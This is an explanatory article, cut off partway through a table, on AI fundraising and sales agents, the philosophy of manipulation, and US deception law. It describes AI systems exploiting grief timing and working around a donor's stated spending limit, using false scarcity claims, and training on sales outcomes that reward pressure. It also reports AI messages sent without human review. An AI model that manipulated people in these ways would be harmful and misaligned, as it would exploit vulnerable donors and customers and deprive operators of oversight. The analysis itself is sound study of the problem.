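# Persuasion and Manipulation in AI Fundraising and Sales

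## AI systems that ask for money

An AI fundraiser is an AI system that itself talks or writes to donors to obtain gifts. An AI sales agent does the same with customers to make sales. Both engage in solicitation, which means any request for money, whether or not the person gets goods in return. The operator is the charity or company that deploys such a system and answers for what it tells people.

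Older fundraising and sales software suggested whom to contact or drafted an email, and an employee decided whether to send it. Newer systems choose the message, send it and answer replies, often with nobody reading the exchange. Universities, hospitals, aid charities, hotels and furniture shops use them. Their spread has revived an old argument about which ways of getting people to give or spend money are legitimate persuasion and which are manipulation.

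### An AI fundraiser at work

A prominent example is the "virtual engagement officer" that Givzey, a Boston company, sells under the name Version2.ai. Each operator gives its agent a name and a computer-generated face. William & Mary, a university in Virginia, calls its agent Wren, and the Illinois Institute of Technology calls its agent Scarlet. Blackbaud, a competitor and large supplier of charity software, lists a "Development Agent" among its products in *What Is Agentic AI and Why It Matters for Social Impact*, a page on the technology.

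The commercial argument for these systems is that organisations are short of staff. In Wilmington Trust's *Raising Money with Autonomous AI Fundraising*, a webinar from late 2025, Givzey's vice president Emily Groccia said that human gift officers look after only about 3% of an organisation's donors. The rest get newsletters and mass appeals. Givzey aims its product mainly at the donors just below that 3%.

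The operator's staff first choose about a thousand donors, much as they would for a newly hired gift officer. Bay Path University in Massachusetts, whose staff spoke at the same webinar, looked for people who had recently given, volunteered or come to an event, and for alumni in key anniversary years. It had just acquired Cambridge College, whose records were messier, so staff also required people on that list to have opened a recent email. NonProfit PRO's *Givzey Autonomous Frontline Fundraiser Gains Memory with Blackbaud Integration* describes how the system gained access to each donor's recent and lifetime giving in the donor database.

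The operator then sets a goal, such as revenue, the share of donors who give again, or the number of people who reply. Bucknell University wanted revenue and filled its list with people who had a history of giving $5,000 or $10,000.

Two components produce the messages. One, which Groccia called the "moves management model", chooses the type of the next message: a request for money, an attempt to build interest (which fundraisers call cultivation), or thanks and news after a gift (stewardship). The other writes the text from the organisation's existing material, such as newsletters, event invitations and web pages. Messages go out about once a month, mostly by text and email, with an occasional video of the avatar or a note that a robot writes with a pen. Vezner explains in *Illinois Tech a Frontrunner in AI Fundraising* that Scarlet uses each donor's replies to tailor later messages.

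Like a human gift officer, the AI system therefore plans its requests for money together with messages that don't ask for money, such as birthday greetings and reunion invitations. Information from outside the operator's records prompts some of these messages. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The A.I. That's Already Raising Money* (2024) gives the example of a graduate who adds an "open to work" badge on LinkedIn and then gets an offer of help from the university's careers office. Spartans Athletics' *Meet Sami, an intelligent Virtual Engagement Officer* (2026) promises supporters of San José State's teams an agent that will recommend where to give and guide them through the donation.

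Humans are involved at a few points. Before the first message, the operator tells everyone on the list that an AI system will contact them, and the system says again that it is an AI when it writes. It passes a donor to a gift officer when the conversation turns to a large gift, a scholarship or a bequest, and it refers a question to staff when it can't find the answer in its material.

Humans now review fewer of the messages before they are sent. In September 2024 Givzey's founder, Adam Martel, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fundraisers at the client institutions were reviewing what the system sent. In August 2025, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) reported that Susan Lewers of Illinois Tech had "a moment of panic" when she found that Scarlet had texted a year-end video to its whole list before she had seen it. She liked the video,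 and she does not approve Scarlet's messages in advance because she would not ask to read her gift officers' emails either. Virtuous, a competitor, describes a service in *Donor engagement services* in which AI drafts every message and a human fundraiser reviews each one. Givzey has kept moving towards less supervision, and its *As Planned Giving Departments Face a Capacity Crisis* (2026) announces a version that seeks gifts in wills on its own.

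The sums have grown fast from a low base. Tests with 119 donors in the summer of 2024 brought in 13 gifts worth $3,400. Between October 2024 and July 2025 the system raised $2 million across 50 institutions, according to company figures published by The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Givzey (2026) announced in March that the total had passed $10 million, including a single gift of $100,000 to La Salle University. Pulse 2.0's *Givzey* put the total at $20 million five months later, across 200 client organisations including UNICEF USA and the Salvation Army. Most gifts are much smaller than La Salle's. The NonProfit Times' *Autonomous AI Fundraisers Already Raising Millions* reports that the agent at Parkland Health Foundation raised $175,052 from 1,282 gifts in its first year, or about $137 a gift.

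These totals don't show how much the donors would have given anyway, which matters because operators tend to pick people who are already inclined to give. Pulse 2.0 reports that about 43% of the donors the system engaged gave more than the year before, but the figure has no comparison group, and some donors raise their gifts every year without any help from AI. Dan Frezza of the College of Charleston, one of the first clients, said in 2024 that he wanted to compare the results with "what a normal world would have otherwise looked like".

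The company's opt-out rate of 0.1% also needs careful interpretation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that in 2024 donors had to opt in. Bay Path instead chose two thousand people, notified them and let them opt out, and ignoring a text takes less effort than objecting to it. Donors express more concern in surveys. *Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026) found that 70.2% of the 1,020 donors surveyed were concerned about charities using bots that pass as humans.

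### Sales agents, and whether they change what people buy

On a shop's website, the AI agent usually appears in a chat window. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes one such agent, Javo. Every page has a chat button, and a visitor who spends 25 seconds on a product page gets a single greeting, in which Javo introduces itself as an AI shopping assistant. Javo runs on a language model with written instructions that list the offers it may make, the tone to use and when to bring in a human. It can search the catalogue, check stock, look up the returns policy and put an item in the basket. A filter checks any price or discount against the shop's own data before the customer sees it.

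The evidence on sales is better than the evidence on fundraising because shops have run randomised experiments. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied 44,614 shoppers who sent a pre-purchase question on a large cross-border retail platform in September and October 2023. Two thirds, chosen at random, got a generative AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic notice that no customer service was available. Sales per shopper were 16.3% higher with the chatbot, or about 27 cents on a base of $1.68. The share who bought something rose from roughly 6.0% to 7.3%, while the average buyer's basket did not change significantly.

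A notice that nobody can help is a weak baseline, and it may have put some people off buying. Fang and colleagues therefore made further comparisons, in which the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Shoppers did not return more of what they bought. It is harder to tell whether the chatbot gave them a reason to buy, such as learning that a cable fits their phone, or won them over with fluent, attentive prose that may have given them no such reason. The data do not separate the two, and the platform did not release the transcripts. Across the platform's AI tools, newer and less active customers responded most, which fits either explanation, since newcomers have more to learn and may also be easier to sway. Two of the five researchers consulted for the platform during the project, and a third worked there.

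The second experiment is larger and more recent. Tannenbaum, who wrote it, founded and runs the company that sells Javo, the agent it tested. Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to an agent built on a general-purpose model, to no agent or, on 20 of the sites, to human chat staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% over no agent, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.1% to 14.9%. That average includes the visitors, about 92%, who never typed anything to it. Javo did about as well as human staff. Of the people who chatted with Javo, 11.26% went on to buy, book or make a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with humans.

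Many of the sites came through Tannenbaum's own client network, so they are not typical of the web. Revenue per visitor with Javo was 10.0% higher than with no agent but 16.9% higher than with the general-purpose agent, which implies that the general-purpose agent brought in about 6% less than no agent at all. A clumsy chatbot may drive buyers away, but the platform in the earlier experiment gained from using a 2023 chatbot. This mismatch is a reason to trust the direction of Tannenbaum's result more than its size. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that these agents get some people to buy who otherwise would not have.

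### How an AI solicitor differs from a human one

The clearest difference between AI and human fundraisers is cost. In Tannenbaum's trial, a conversation with Javo cost $0.06 and one with a human associate cost $3.40. MK Young, who runs fundraising at Bay Path, estimated that giving a thousand donors the same attention would take eight to ten people. At those prices, the operator can approach people it would never have paid anyone to contact. The College of Charleston's first list included donors who had given between $25 and $50, and such donors can now get a personal message every month for years.

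AI and human fundraisers also differ in what they remember about donors. Olga Moshinsky Woltman, writing in The NonProfit Times, cites an average stay of 16 to 24 months for a front-line fundraiser, after which the donor has to start again with a stranger. An AI fundraiser can keep the whole correspondence. But human fundraisers also deliberately leave some details out of their records. Frezza told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that over his career he had kept "very personal things" out of the donor record, and that he did not yet know how to make the software do the same.

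A single system also behaves much the same way in every conversation. This makes it easier to audit than a team of forty people, but a fault that would have been limited to one employee can affect everyone the system talks to. Auditors in the Javo trial found forbidden pressure tactics, such as false claims of scarcity, in 0.01% of the agent's messages. At that rate, 452,000 conversations of typical length would include about 180 such messages.

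The difference that matters most for manipulation is that developers can tune the system on results. Javo's training used pairs of sellers' replies from similar points in real conversations. The model learned to favour replies that came before a booking or a stated wish to buy over replies that came before the customer stalled or left. This signal doesn't distinguish replies that informed the customer from replies that wore the customer down. The developers therefore added examples that taught rules, such as making no unauthorised offers and handing over to a human on request. Tannenbaum tested a version without those examples. It sold slightly better to simulated customers than the full version (7.13 out of 10 against 7.01) but did far worse on a test of completing shop tasks within store policy (58% against 73%).

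Human sellers also learn from results, but they get tired and embarrassed. Most people who have asked a widow for money twice will hesitate before asking a third time. Software won't hesitate unless somebody designs it to, though it also never loses its temper with a caller at the end of a long shift. Nathan Chappell, an executive at the data firm DonorSearch, worried in 2024 that a bot versed in psychology and consumer research would not know "the difference between asking someone for money and manipulating someone to give", a difference that people also disagree about.

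### A disputed case

Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication. Rational persuasion does this by offering reasons and evidence the person can weigh. Coercion uses force or threats. Deception causes a false belief through a statement, an omission or the overall impression. Manipulation is influence, other than coercion or rational persuasion, that works by leading someone to think, feel or choose badly, although philosophers dispute the exact definition. Deception is a common way to manipulate people, but a message can also manipulate them when every word is true.

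In an invented case, Margaret, a 71-year-old retired bus driver, gives $50 a year to the hospital where her husband Tom died. In March the hospital's AI fundraiser, which has told her that it is an AI system, thanks her for her gift. She replies that the nurses were kind, and that she spent Tom's last nine nights in a plastic chair beside his bed. In November, in the week of the anniversary of his death, the system texts her that this may be a hard week and that the ward is buying recliners so that relatives can sleep next to patients. It asks if she would like to give one, which costs $400, in Tom's name. Margaret answers that she lives on a pension and that $50 is her limit. The system replies that $50 would be very welcome, and adds that $34 a month for a year would pay for a whole recliner, with a small plaque, and she signs up.

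The ward does need the recliners, and Margaret can cancel whenever she likes. The hospital's head of fundraising considers the exchange a model of good practice because Margaret explained what mattered to her and the hospital offered her a way to act on it. Margaret's daughter reads the messages and objects to the second request, because her mother had named a limit and the system worked around it. A volunteer on the ward doesn't mind the instalments but objects to the timing. The system sent the appeal that week because bereaved donors had been more likely to respond near an anniversary. Margaret is pleased about the recliner, but nobody has told her why she got the text that week.

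## What makes an attempt to influence someone manipulative

Margaret's daughter objects to the pressure in the hospital's texts, and the ward volunteer objects to their timing. Different philosophical accounts of manipulation focus on pressure, hidden influence or several other features, and they disagree about ordinary cases.

Most philosophers look for a narrower definition of manipulation than "any influence between rational persuasion and coercion". That broad definition would be simple, but it would include dressing up for a job interview, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). It seems odd to call this manipulative, even though good clothes on one day tell the interviewer almost nothing about the applicant.

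Four invented cases illustrate the differences. In each, the hospital's AI fundraiser has said it is an AI system and is seeking a gift. In the story case, it sends a donor a true and moving account of a man who slept in a plastic chair beside his dying wife, and asks for help buying recliners. In the guilt case, it writes to a former patient who hasn't given this year and tells her that the nurses who sat up with her are still hoping to hear from her. In the nagging case, it calls a man every Tuesday about the same $50 and tells him it will keep calling until he gives. In the default case, the donation page opens with $75 already selected because the operator has found that many people don't change the selected amount.

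### Influence that bypasses reason

One suggestion is that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what people do without engaging their capacity to deliberate. The clearest example would be subliminal advertising, if it worked the way people imagine. But the definition covers hardly anything if read strictly. The donor who gets the story, the former patient and the man with the ringing phone all do some thinking. Only the default might take effect without any thought.

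A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulative. That includes the guilt and the nagging, but also the true story and graphic warnings about smoking. Defenders can reply that emotions are often a reasonable response to the facts and so belong to reason. This seems right, but they still have to explain which emotional appeals are manipulative. Researchers who test language models still use a version of the idea. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason.

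In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argued that a manipulator can leave the other person's reasoning unimpaired. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months' time. He spends those months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and facts she can check, so that she will believe the lie, but he has to leave the country before he can tell it. She reasoned well throughout, and everything she learned from him was true. If she later read about the plan in his diary, she could still fairly say that he had manipulated her.

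In a darker case, Jacques believes that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, shows him the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques accepts them and kills himself, though James has not exploited any bias or impaired his judgement. Gorin concludes that manipulators care only whether a reason will produce the behaviour they want, and a good reason sometimes does this better than a bad one.

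Like these men, an AI fundraiser that answers questions truthfully for a year only because truthful answers raise more money is telling the truth for a selfish purpose. But both men conceal a plan that the other person would badly want to know about, while a donor who knows she is writing to a fundraiser can expect a request for money. Gorin's cases are good evidence that true statements and sound arguments can be used to manipulate, but weaker evidence that giving good reasons for a selfish purpose is manipulative when nothing is concealed.

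### Hidden influence

The account of manipulation that has most influenced debates about technology centers on concealment. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

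The best argument for this account is that it explains why people feel manipulated when they learn afterwards what moved them. They often find that they had misunderstood their own motives. The account also explains the worry about data, since a company with a detailed profile of someone can work out when that person is easiest to sway. It fits the volunteer's complaint about the anniversary text well, and also the default case, if donors don't notice that the preselected figure is affecting them. Susser and colleagues accept some designs that steer people, such as nutrition labels, which help people think, but they find it plausibly manipulative to put the healthy food at eye level so that diners choose it without noticing why.

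Nagging is the hardest counterexample to the view that manipulative influence must be hidden. The Tuesday caller hides neither its aim nor its method, and the man knows exactly why he is thinking about $50. Guilt trips can be just as open. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that such tactics can succeed even when the target is aware of them. Some philosophers instead say that manipulators hide their intentions by pretending to want something else. This fits Gorin's liar, who poses as a helpful friend, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager is open about wanting one.

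Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert influence. Once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other fact, so strictly speaking the manipulator has succeeded only if the target stays unaware. This fits a salesman whose flattery is transparent quite well, but not the Tuesday caller, which never tried to hide anything. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, also draw on the philosopher Anne Barnhill to argue that someone can see clearly that another person is making them feel guilty, feel guilty anyway, and act on it. They consider whether to reclassify open guilt trips as coercion, but a former patient who can delete a text is hardly being coerced.

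### Trickery, and when guilt is fitting

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that manipulating someone means leading them astray. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. A belief should be true, and people should attend to it when it is relevant. A desire should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A person acts manipulatively by trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. Lying is therefore one kind of manipulation. He also gives the example of a charity scam that collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on salaries and other overheads.

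This account's main advantage is that it distinguishes between emotional appeals. Noggle considers someone who vividly describes starving children so that the listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. He calls this moral persuasion, and by the same reasoning the hospital's true story would not be manipulative either.

Whether an appeal to guilt is manipulative depends on whether the guilt is deserved. Suppose a former patient pledged $100 to a hospital ward, the ward ordered a chair because it expected the money, and she forgot to pay. Some guilt is reasonable, and a reminder that prompts it draws her attention to something that matters. If she never promised anything, the same message encourages her to feel she has let the nurses down when she hasn't. The guilt should also be proportionate, since a forgotten pledge warrants some embarrassment but not a week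 of shame. People who disagree about what the well-off owe the sick will also disagree about when guilt is deserved.

Noggle settles such disagreements by asking what the influencer believes. An appeal is manipulative if the person making it thinks the feeling it aims to provoke is out of place, just as a statement is a lie if the speaker believes it is false. A practical advantage of this test is that people can tell whether they are manipulating someone. It also means that an advertiser who sincerely believes a car will make its buyer young and attractive is not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this and adds that the advertiser may be at fault in other ways. The test is more awkward to apply to an AI fundraiser, because it is unclear whether the system has any view about how guilty a former patient ought to feel.

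Nagging is again the hardest case. The man who gives in on the fifth Tuesday may simply have decided that it is worth $50 to stop the calls, and he can decide that without having acquired a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

### Pressure

A different account, which treats manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion, easily covers nagging. The bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best choice and could say no, but agrees because refusing feels awkward. The Tuesday caller also makes refusing uncomfortable, and so, to a lesser degree, does the message about the waiting nurses.

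The pressure view fails as a complete definition because plenty of manipulation involves no pressure. Shakespeare's Iago convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful by dropping hints and leaving a handkerchief where it will mislead, without ever threatening him. The preselected $75 also applies little or no pressure. Most defenders of the pressure view therefore treat pressure as only one way to manipulate. The philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence through either deception or playing on a supposed weakness.

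That covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why trickery and pressure both count as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle proposed in 2025 that both work by causing mistakes. Someone under pressure mistakenly acts against their own better judgement. This would explain the case of a man who knows he can't spare $50 but pays it because the calls have worn him out. It wouldn't explain the case of a man who weighs up the calls and sensibly pays to stop them, though he has at least as good a reason to complain.

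### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* defines manipulation as negligent influence, focusing on what manipulators neglect rather than what they try to do. A manipulator picks a method because it is effective and doesn't care whether it helps the other person see reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. On Klenk's account, a persuader uses a method that does reveal reasons to the other person, and would have chosen a different method if it had not. Anyone who fails either condition is manipulating.

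A picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons as well as an argument can, so Klenk doesn't rule out the hospital's story. Klenk also doesn't require sellers to care about their customers' lives, since someone can put up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine without caring who buys it. The best case for the account is a cafeteria manager who puts the salad where pupils will reach for it. He doesn't want them to believe or feel anything faulty, so it is hard to accuse him of trickery, but he isn't helping them see why salad is good for them. The operator that preselects $75 is in the same position. Gorin's liar also counts as manipulative, because he would have dropped the good advice as soon as it stopped working.

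The definition covers too much. Suppose two hospitals send the same honest letter, one because it explains what the money is for and the other because it raised more money than twelve other letters in a test. Under the definition, only the second hospital manipulates its donors, although both hospitals give the same reasons. Taken literally, the definition also covers a sincere volunteer who makes a bad argument. Klenk accepts a broad definition, under which lovers and the parents of small children manipulate all the time, and treats whether they do anything wrong as a separate question.

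### Doing without a definition

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have concluded that manipulation can't be defined. Felicia Ackerman listed typical features of manipulation, such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on impulses, and argued that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen develops the idea at length in a 2025 book. Cohen thinks people call an influence manipulation when it strikes them as operating a person like a machine. This resemblance comes in degrees, and it is stronger if, for instance, the influence exploits a psychological weakness, isn't transparent, or departs from what people would expect in the situation.

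This explains better than any definition why people call both a hidden default and open nagging manipulative. It is less useful in borderline cases, where an auditor most needs help. Jongepier and Klenk add that if manipulative acts have no feature in common, there may be no single moral reason against all of them. Barnhill advises identifying the particular feature that prompts the accusation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

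The verdicts in the table follow from the definitions, with the strict version of the bypassing account in the top row.

| Account | True, moving story | Guilt appeal | Open nagging | Default amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | Only if it takes effect without any thought |
| Hidden influence | No | No, if open | No | Yes, if donors can't easily notice its effect |
| Trickery | No, if the sender thinks the feeling suits the facts | Yes, if the sender thinks the guilt undeserved | Hard to see how | Yes, if the sender means it to carry more weight than it should |
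| Pressure | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if chosen only because it works | Yes, if chosen only because it works | Yes | Yes, if chosen only because it works |
| No single definition | Little resemblance | Some resemblance | Some resemblance | Some resemblance |

Several of these answers depend on why somebody chose the message, which may not be clear from its text. An auditor applying the trickery or indifference accounts would need to see the operator's instructions and test results as well as the transcript.

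### Can a system that intends nothing manipulate anyone?

Most of these accounts were written with human manipulators in mind, and an operator might argue that they don't apply to software. The argument has four steps.

1. Nobody manipulates another person without an intention to influence them.
2. An AI fundraiser has no intentions.
3. An AI fundraiser therefore cannot manipulate a donor.
4. Donors who give because of its messages are therefore not victims of manipulation.

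The philosopher Marcia Baron imagines someone apologising to a friend for manipulating him, then adding that he didn't mean to and hadn't realised he was doing it. The apology sounds strange, which suggests that manipulation can't be purely accidental. But it may not require much intention. Baron thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do something while being reckless about how. Kate Manne goes further with the case of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan makes them feel guilty and arguably manipulates them, without consciously intending to do either. But Joan has a mind, so her case doesn't show that software can manipulate.

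One reply is to look for the intention in the people behind the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) says an intention can be imputed to an AI system from its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions or effects that somebody could have foreseen. If the hospital's head of fundraising told the system to write to widows near the anniversary, the intention is plainly hers. If the system picked that week by itself, from a pattern in past gifts, nobody at the hospital may have thought about anniversaries. Any imputed intention then has to rest on what the hospital could have foreseen. An operator that tells software to find whatever raises the most money can expect it to find some methods that a decent fundraiser would avoid. That makes the operator careless, which is a serious charge, but carelessness is different from intending to exploit grief.

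Another reply is that software can have intentions, at least in a functional sense. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) includes a more precise test, devised by Ward and colleagues. Under this test, a system intended an outcome if another course of action would have been just as attractive to it had the outcome been guaranteed either way.

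Suppose the system prefers sending the former patient the message about the waiting nurses to sending her a plain request. It intends the gift, because it would have no reason for that preference if she were certain to give either way. It also intends her guilt, as a means to the gift, because the preference would disappear if a plain request made her feel just as guilty, and therefore just as likely to give. Her conversation with her sister is a side effect, because the system would still prefer the message about the nurses if she were certain to mention either message to her sister.

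Training on revenue makes such goals more likely. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), the main source on such incentives, argues that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them, because its rewards tend to depend on what they do. A system with this incentive doesn't necessarily act on it. Javo, the shopping agent trained to favour replies that came before a sale, might only be repeating phrases that worked, without planning anything. A system that passes Ward's test may still not meet Noggle's definition, because it might intend the former patient to feel guilty without having any view on whether the guilt is deserved.

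Accounts that don't require a bad intention avoid this problem. Klenk's conditions concern what the influencer would have chosen in different circumstances, which engineers can test more easily on software than on a person. They can give the system a choice between a message that informs donors and one that raises slightly more money but tells them nothing, and see which it sends. Negligence suggests a duty of care, though, and software can't owe one to anyone, so the blame passes to whoever should have designed the system to take care.

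The final step of the argument is open to a separate objection. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) distinguishes the act of manipulating from what happens to the person manipulated. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's jealousy would have come about in the same way and Othello would have the same complaint. Klenk proposes that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, whether or not the thing that influenced them has a mind. This proposal depends heavily on what "in the right way" means. An unlawfully evicted tenant moves house because of an injustice, but nobody would call the move manipulated. The cyborg example is still convincing without the theory. Even if software can't intend anything, and so isn't to blame, the donor has the same complaint.

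### Why manipulation is wrong, and whether it always is

The most common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life. Susser and colleagues argue that people can't make a decision their own if they can't see what is shaping it. Margaret could not allow for the timing of the text because she didn't know about it. The philosopher Sarah Buss disagrees. She argues that manipulators usually leave the choice to the other person, and that people who value their autonomy still welcome a good deal of manipulation, especially in courtship. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, also hold that someone can be fully autonomous and manipulated at once, and that showing a technology reduces anyone's autonomy requires evidence. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can answer that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to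 achieve their own aims, even when they keep the power to choose.

Harm is easier to identify. Margaret lives on a pension and has committed to $34 a month. But some manipulation benefits its target, and few philosophers think that this alone makes it innocent. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) offers a broader argument from welfare, that manipulators displace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. His earlier *Manipulation As Theft* (2022) explains that this matters because those people are likely to know things about their own lives that outsiders don't. The hospital's system has data on how Margaret responds to a text in November but not on what she owes for heating.

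A third explanation is disrespect. Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", useful if they move someone and otherwise of no interest. In Massimo Renzo's version, manipulators turn a person's own ability to reason and choose into a tool for their purposes. This explanation comes closest to what troubles people about software tuned on revenue, which selects sentences by their results. Respect must still permit more than dry argument, or the true story about the man in the chair would be disrespectful too. Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong and thinks it is wrong only when it infringes some other right. The Tuesday calls might infringe a right to be left alone, but it is harder to name the right that a preselected $75 would infringe.

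In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, supported by both the argument from respect and the argument from welfare. He is more cautious about a legal right, because a general ban on manipulation could be vague and forbid too much. He would begin by prohibiting the most egregious practices, arguing that some manipulators take things from people just as thieves do.

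Hardly anyone thinks that manipulation is always wrong all things considered. If an interrogator could trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, most people would want him to do it. A common view is that manipulation always counts against an action but that other considerations can outweigh it. Baron holds that in some settings it doesn't count against an action at all, and bluffing in a game is a natural example. Cohen goes further and says that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people constantly use it in small ways to put each other at ease. Gorin finds nothing at all wrong with a doctor wording the options so that a severely depressed patient will choose what she would want when well.

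These exceptions have little in common with a request for money. Gorin's patient can't respond properly to reasons at the time, and the doctor is serving the patient's considered wishes. Most donors and shoppers can respond to reasons, and whoever chooses the words wants their money. Even someone who thinks a good cause can justify manipulation would have to explain why the hospital couldn't have told Margaret what a recliner costs and let her decide.

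## Deception and the law on charitable appeals

A US regulator that accuses a charity or a shop of deception doesn't usually have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. The main legal question is what the audience was likely to believe, so whether software can intend anything matters much less in court than in philosophy. But lawmakers and judges developed the rules for advertisements and phone scripts that are the same for everyone. The Constitution also gives charities some protections that shops don't have.

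### The federal test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, is the main US consumer protection agency. It enforces a law against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Unfairness has its own test, based on injury. For deception, the agency set out three elements in a policy statement in 1983:

1. A statement, omission or other practice is likely to mislead people.
2. Those people are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
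3. The point is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide.

The FTC (2016) repeated this test in a later policy on advertisements disguised as other content, and many state laws use something similar.

A practice only has to be "likely" to mislead, so the agency doesn't need to find an actual victim. The second element protects sellers from complaints based on unreasonable readings. In an example the 1983 statement borrows from an older case, bakers outside Denmark may sell "Danish pastry" even if a few people believe it all comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and a claim that misleads a significant minority of reasonable people is deceptive. When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

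The agency judges a message by its net impression, meaning what a reasonable member of the audience would understand from the whole message. Suppose a hospital sends a picture of a new recliner with the words "$34 a month helps families stay close", then spends the donations on its car park. The sentence may be true, because families use the car park, but most people who saw the picture would think they were paying for recliners.

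Omissions can mislead in the same way. A charity can't leave out a fact if the omission leaves donors with a false belief about something that matters to them, though it doesn't have to disclose everything they might like to know. Correcting the belief later doesn't always prevent a violation. Under the 1983 statement, a seller who uses a misleading claim to get someone's attention may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

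None of the three elements requires intent. The law professor Lauren Willis explains in *Deception by Design* that legislators left it out of most laws on deceptive business practices partly because it is hard to prove. She adds that businesses can now produce deceptive messages without anyone intending to, by using software to find out what sells. If regulators had to prove intent, they might have no case when an AI system produced the deceptive message.

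The test covers some of what happened to Margaret, the widow who agreed to pay $34 a month for a recliner. If the hospital spent her money on something else, it very probably deceived her. The timing of the text is harder to judge. She might have answered differently had she known the reason for it, but it isn't clear what false belief she formed by not being told, unless she thought the message was a spontaneous act of sympathy. Deception law is therefore poorly suited to the ward volunteer's complaint, though it deals well with the recliner.

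### Which fundraisers the law covers

The FTC might not be able to sue the hospital anyway. Its authority over corporations covers those that do business for their own profit or their members' profit. In *Community Blood Bank of Kansas City Area Inc v. Federal Trade Commission*, a federal appeals court decided in 1969 that this leaves out genuine nonprofits. In a later case that *The Federal Trade Commission* summarises, however, the Supreme Court let the agency pursue the California Dental Association, a nonprofit that brought economic benefits to its members, who were dentists in business.

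The FTC has also sued sham charities, on the theory that an organisation that exists to enrich its managers is not really a nonprofit. In 2015 it joined all fifty states and the District of Columbia in suing four cancer charities that had spent almost nothing on patients. *FTC lacks jurisdiction over nonprofits, even sham ones, court rules* (2024) describes a ruling that weakens this theory. The FTC had accused Grand Canyon University, an Arizona nonprofit, of serving the interests of a for-profit company and its chief executive. The court held that the agency had no authority over the university even if the accusation was true.

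For-profit companies that raise money for charities have no such exemption. They must also obey the Telemarketing Sales Rule, a federal regulation on phone solicitation. The rule forbids them to misrepresent a charity's purpose or how it will use a gift, and it bans most calls that play a prerecorded message.

States fill most of the remaining gap. Their attorneys general can use consumer protection laws, charitable solicitation laws and the law of charitable trusts. Most states also require charities to register and file reports. These powers apply to a genuine charity that writes its own appeals.

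AI fundraisers could shift much of the enforcement work from the FTC to the states. A charity that wanted to contact a million people used to need a paid fundraising company, which the FTC could sue. A hospital that runs its own AI fundraiser may no longer need such a company. The FTC has jurisdiction over the for-profit company that supplies the software, but the supplier can argue that it sells a tool and that the hospital does the asking. Courts haven't settled that argument, which will probably be weaker for a vendor whose system chooses and sends the message than for one that sells a text editor.

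### Associated Community Services

The largest case against a paid fundraiser, Associated Community Services (ACS), shows how the rules work when the appeals stay the same. ACS was a Michigan company that raised money by phone for small charities with causes such as cancer, veterans and firefighters. The FTC (2021) and agencies from 38 states and the District of Columbia alleged that ACS made more than 1.3 billion calls to 67 million phone numbers between 2016 and September 2019. The defendants settled, so no court tried the allegations, but many of the figures in the complaint come from the charities' own tax returns.

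ACS and its sister companies usually kept between 80 and 90 cents of every dollar. They often divided the fee between two contracts, so that a charity could report paying one company 55 or 60% and leave out the 25 or 30% it paid the other. From 2016 to 2018 donors gave more than $90 million, and the companies received more than $77 million of it. The charities spent most of the rest on things other than what the callers had described.

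| Charity | What donors heard or read | What the charity reported spending on it |
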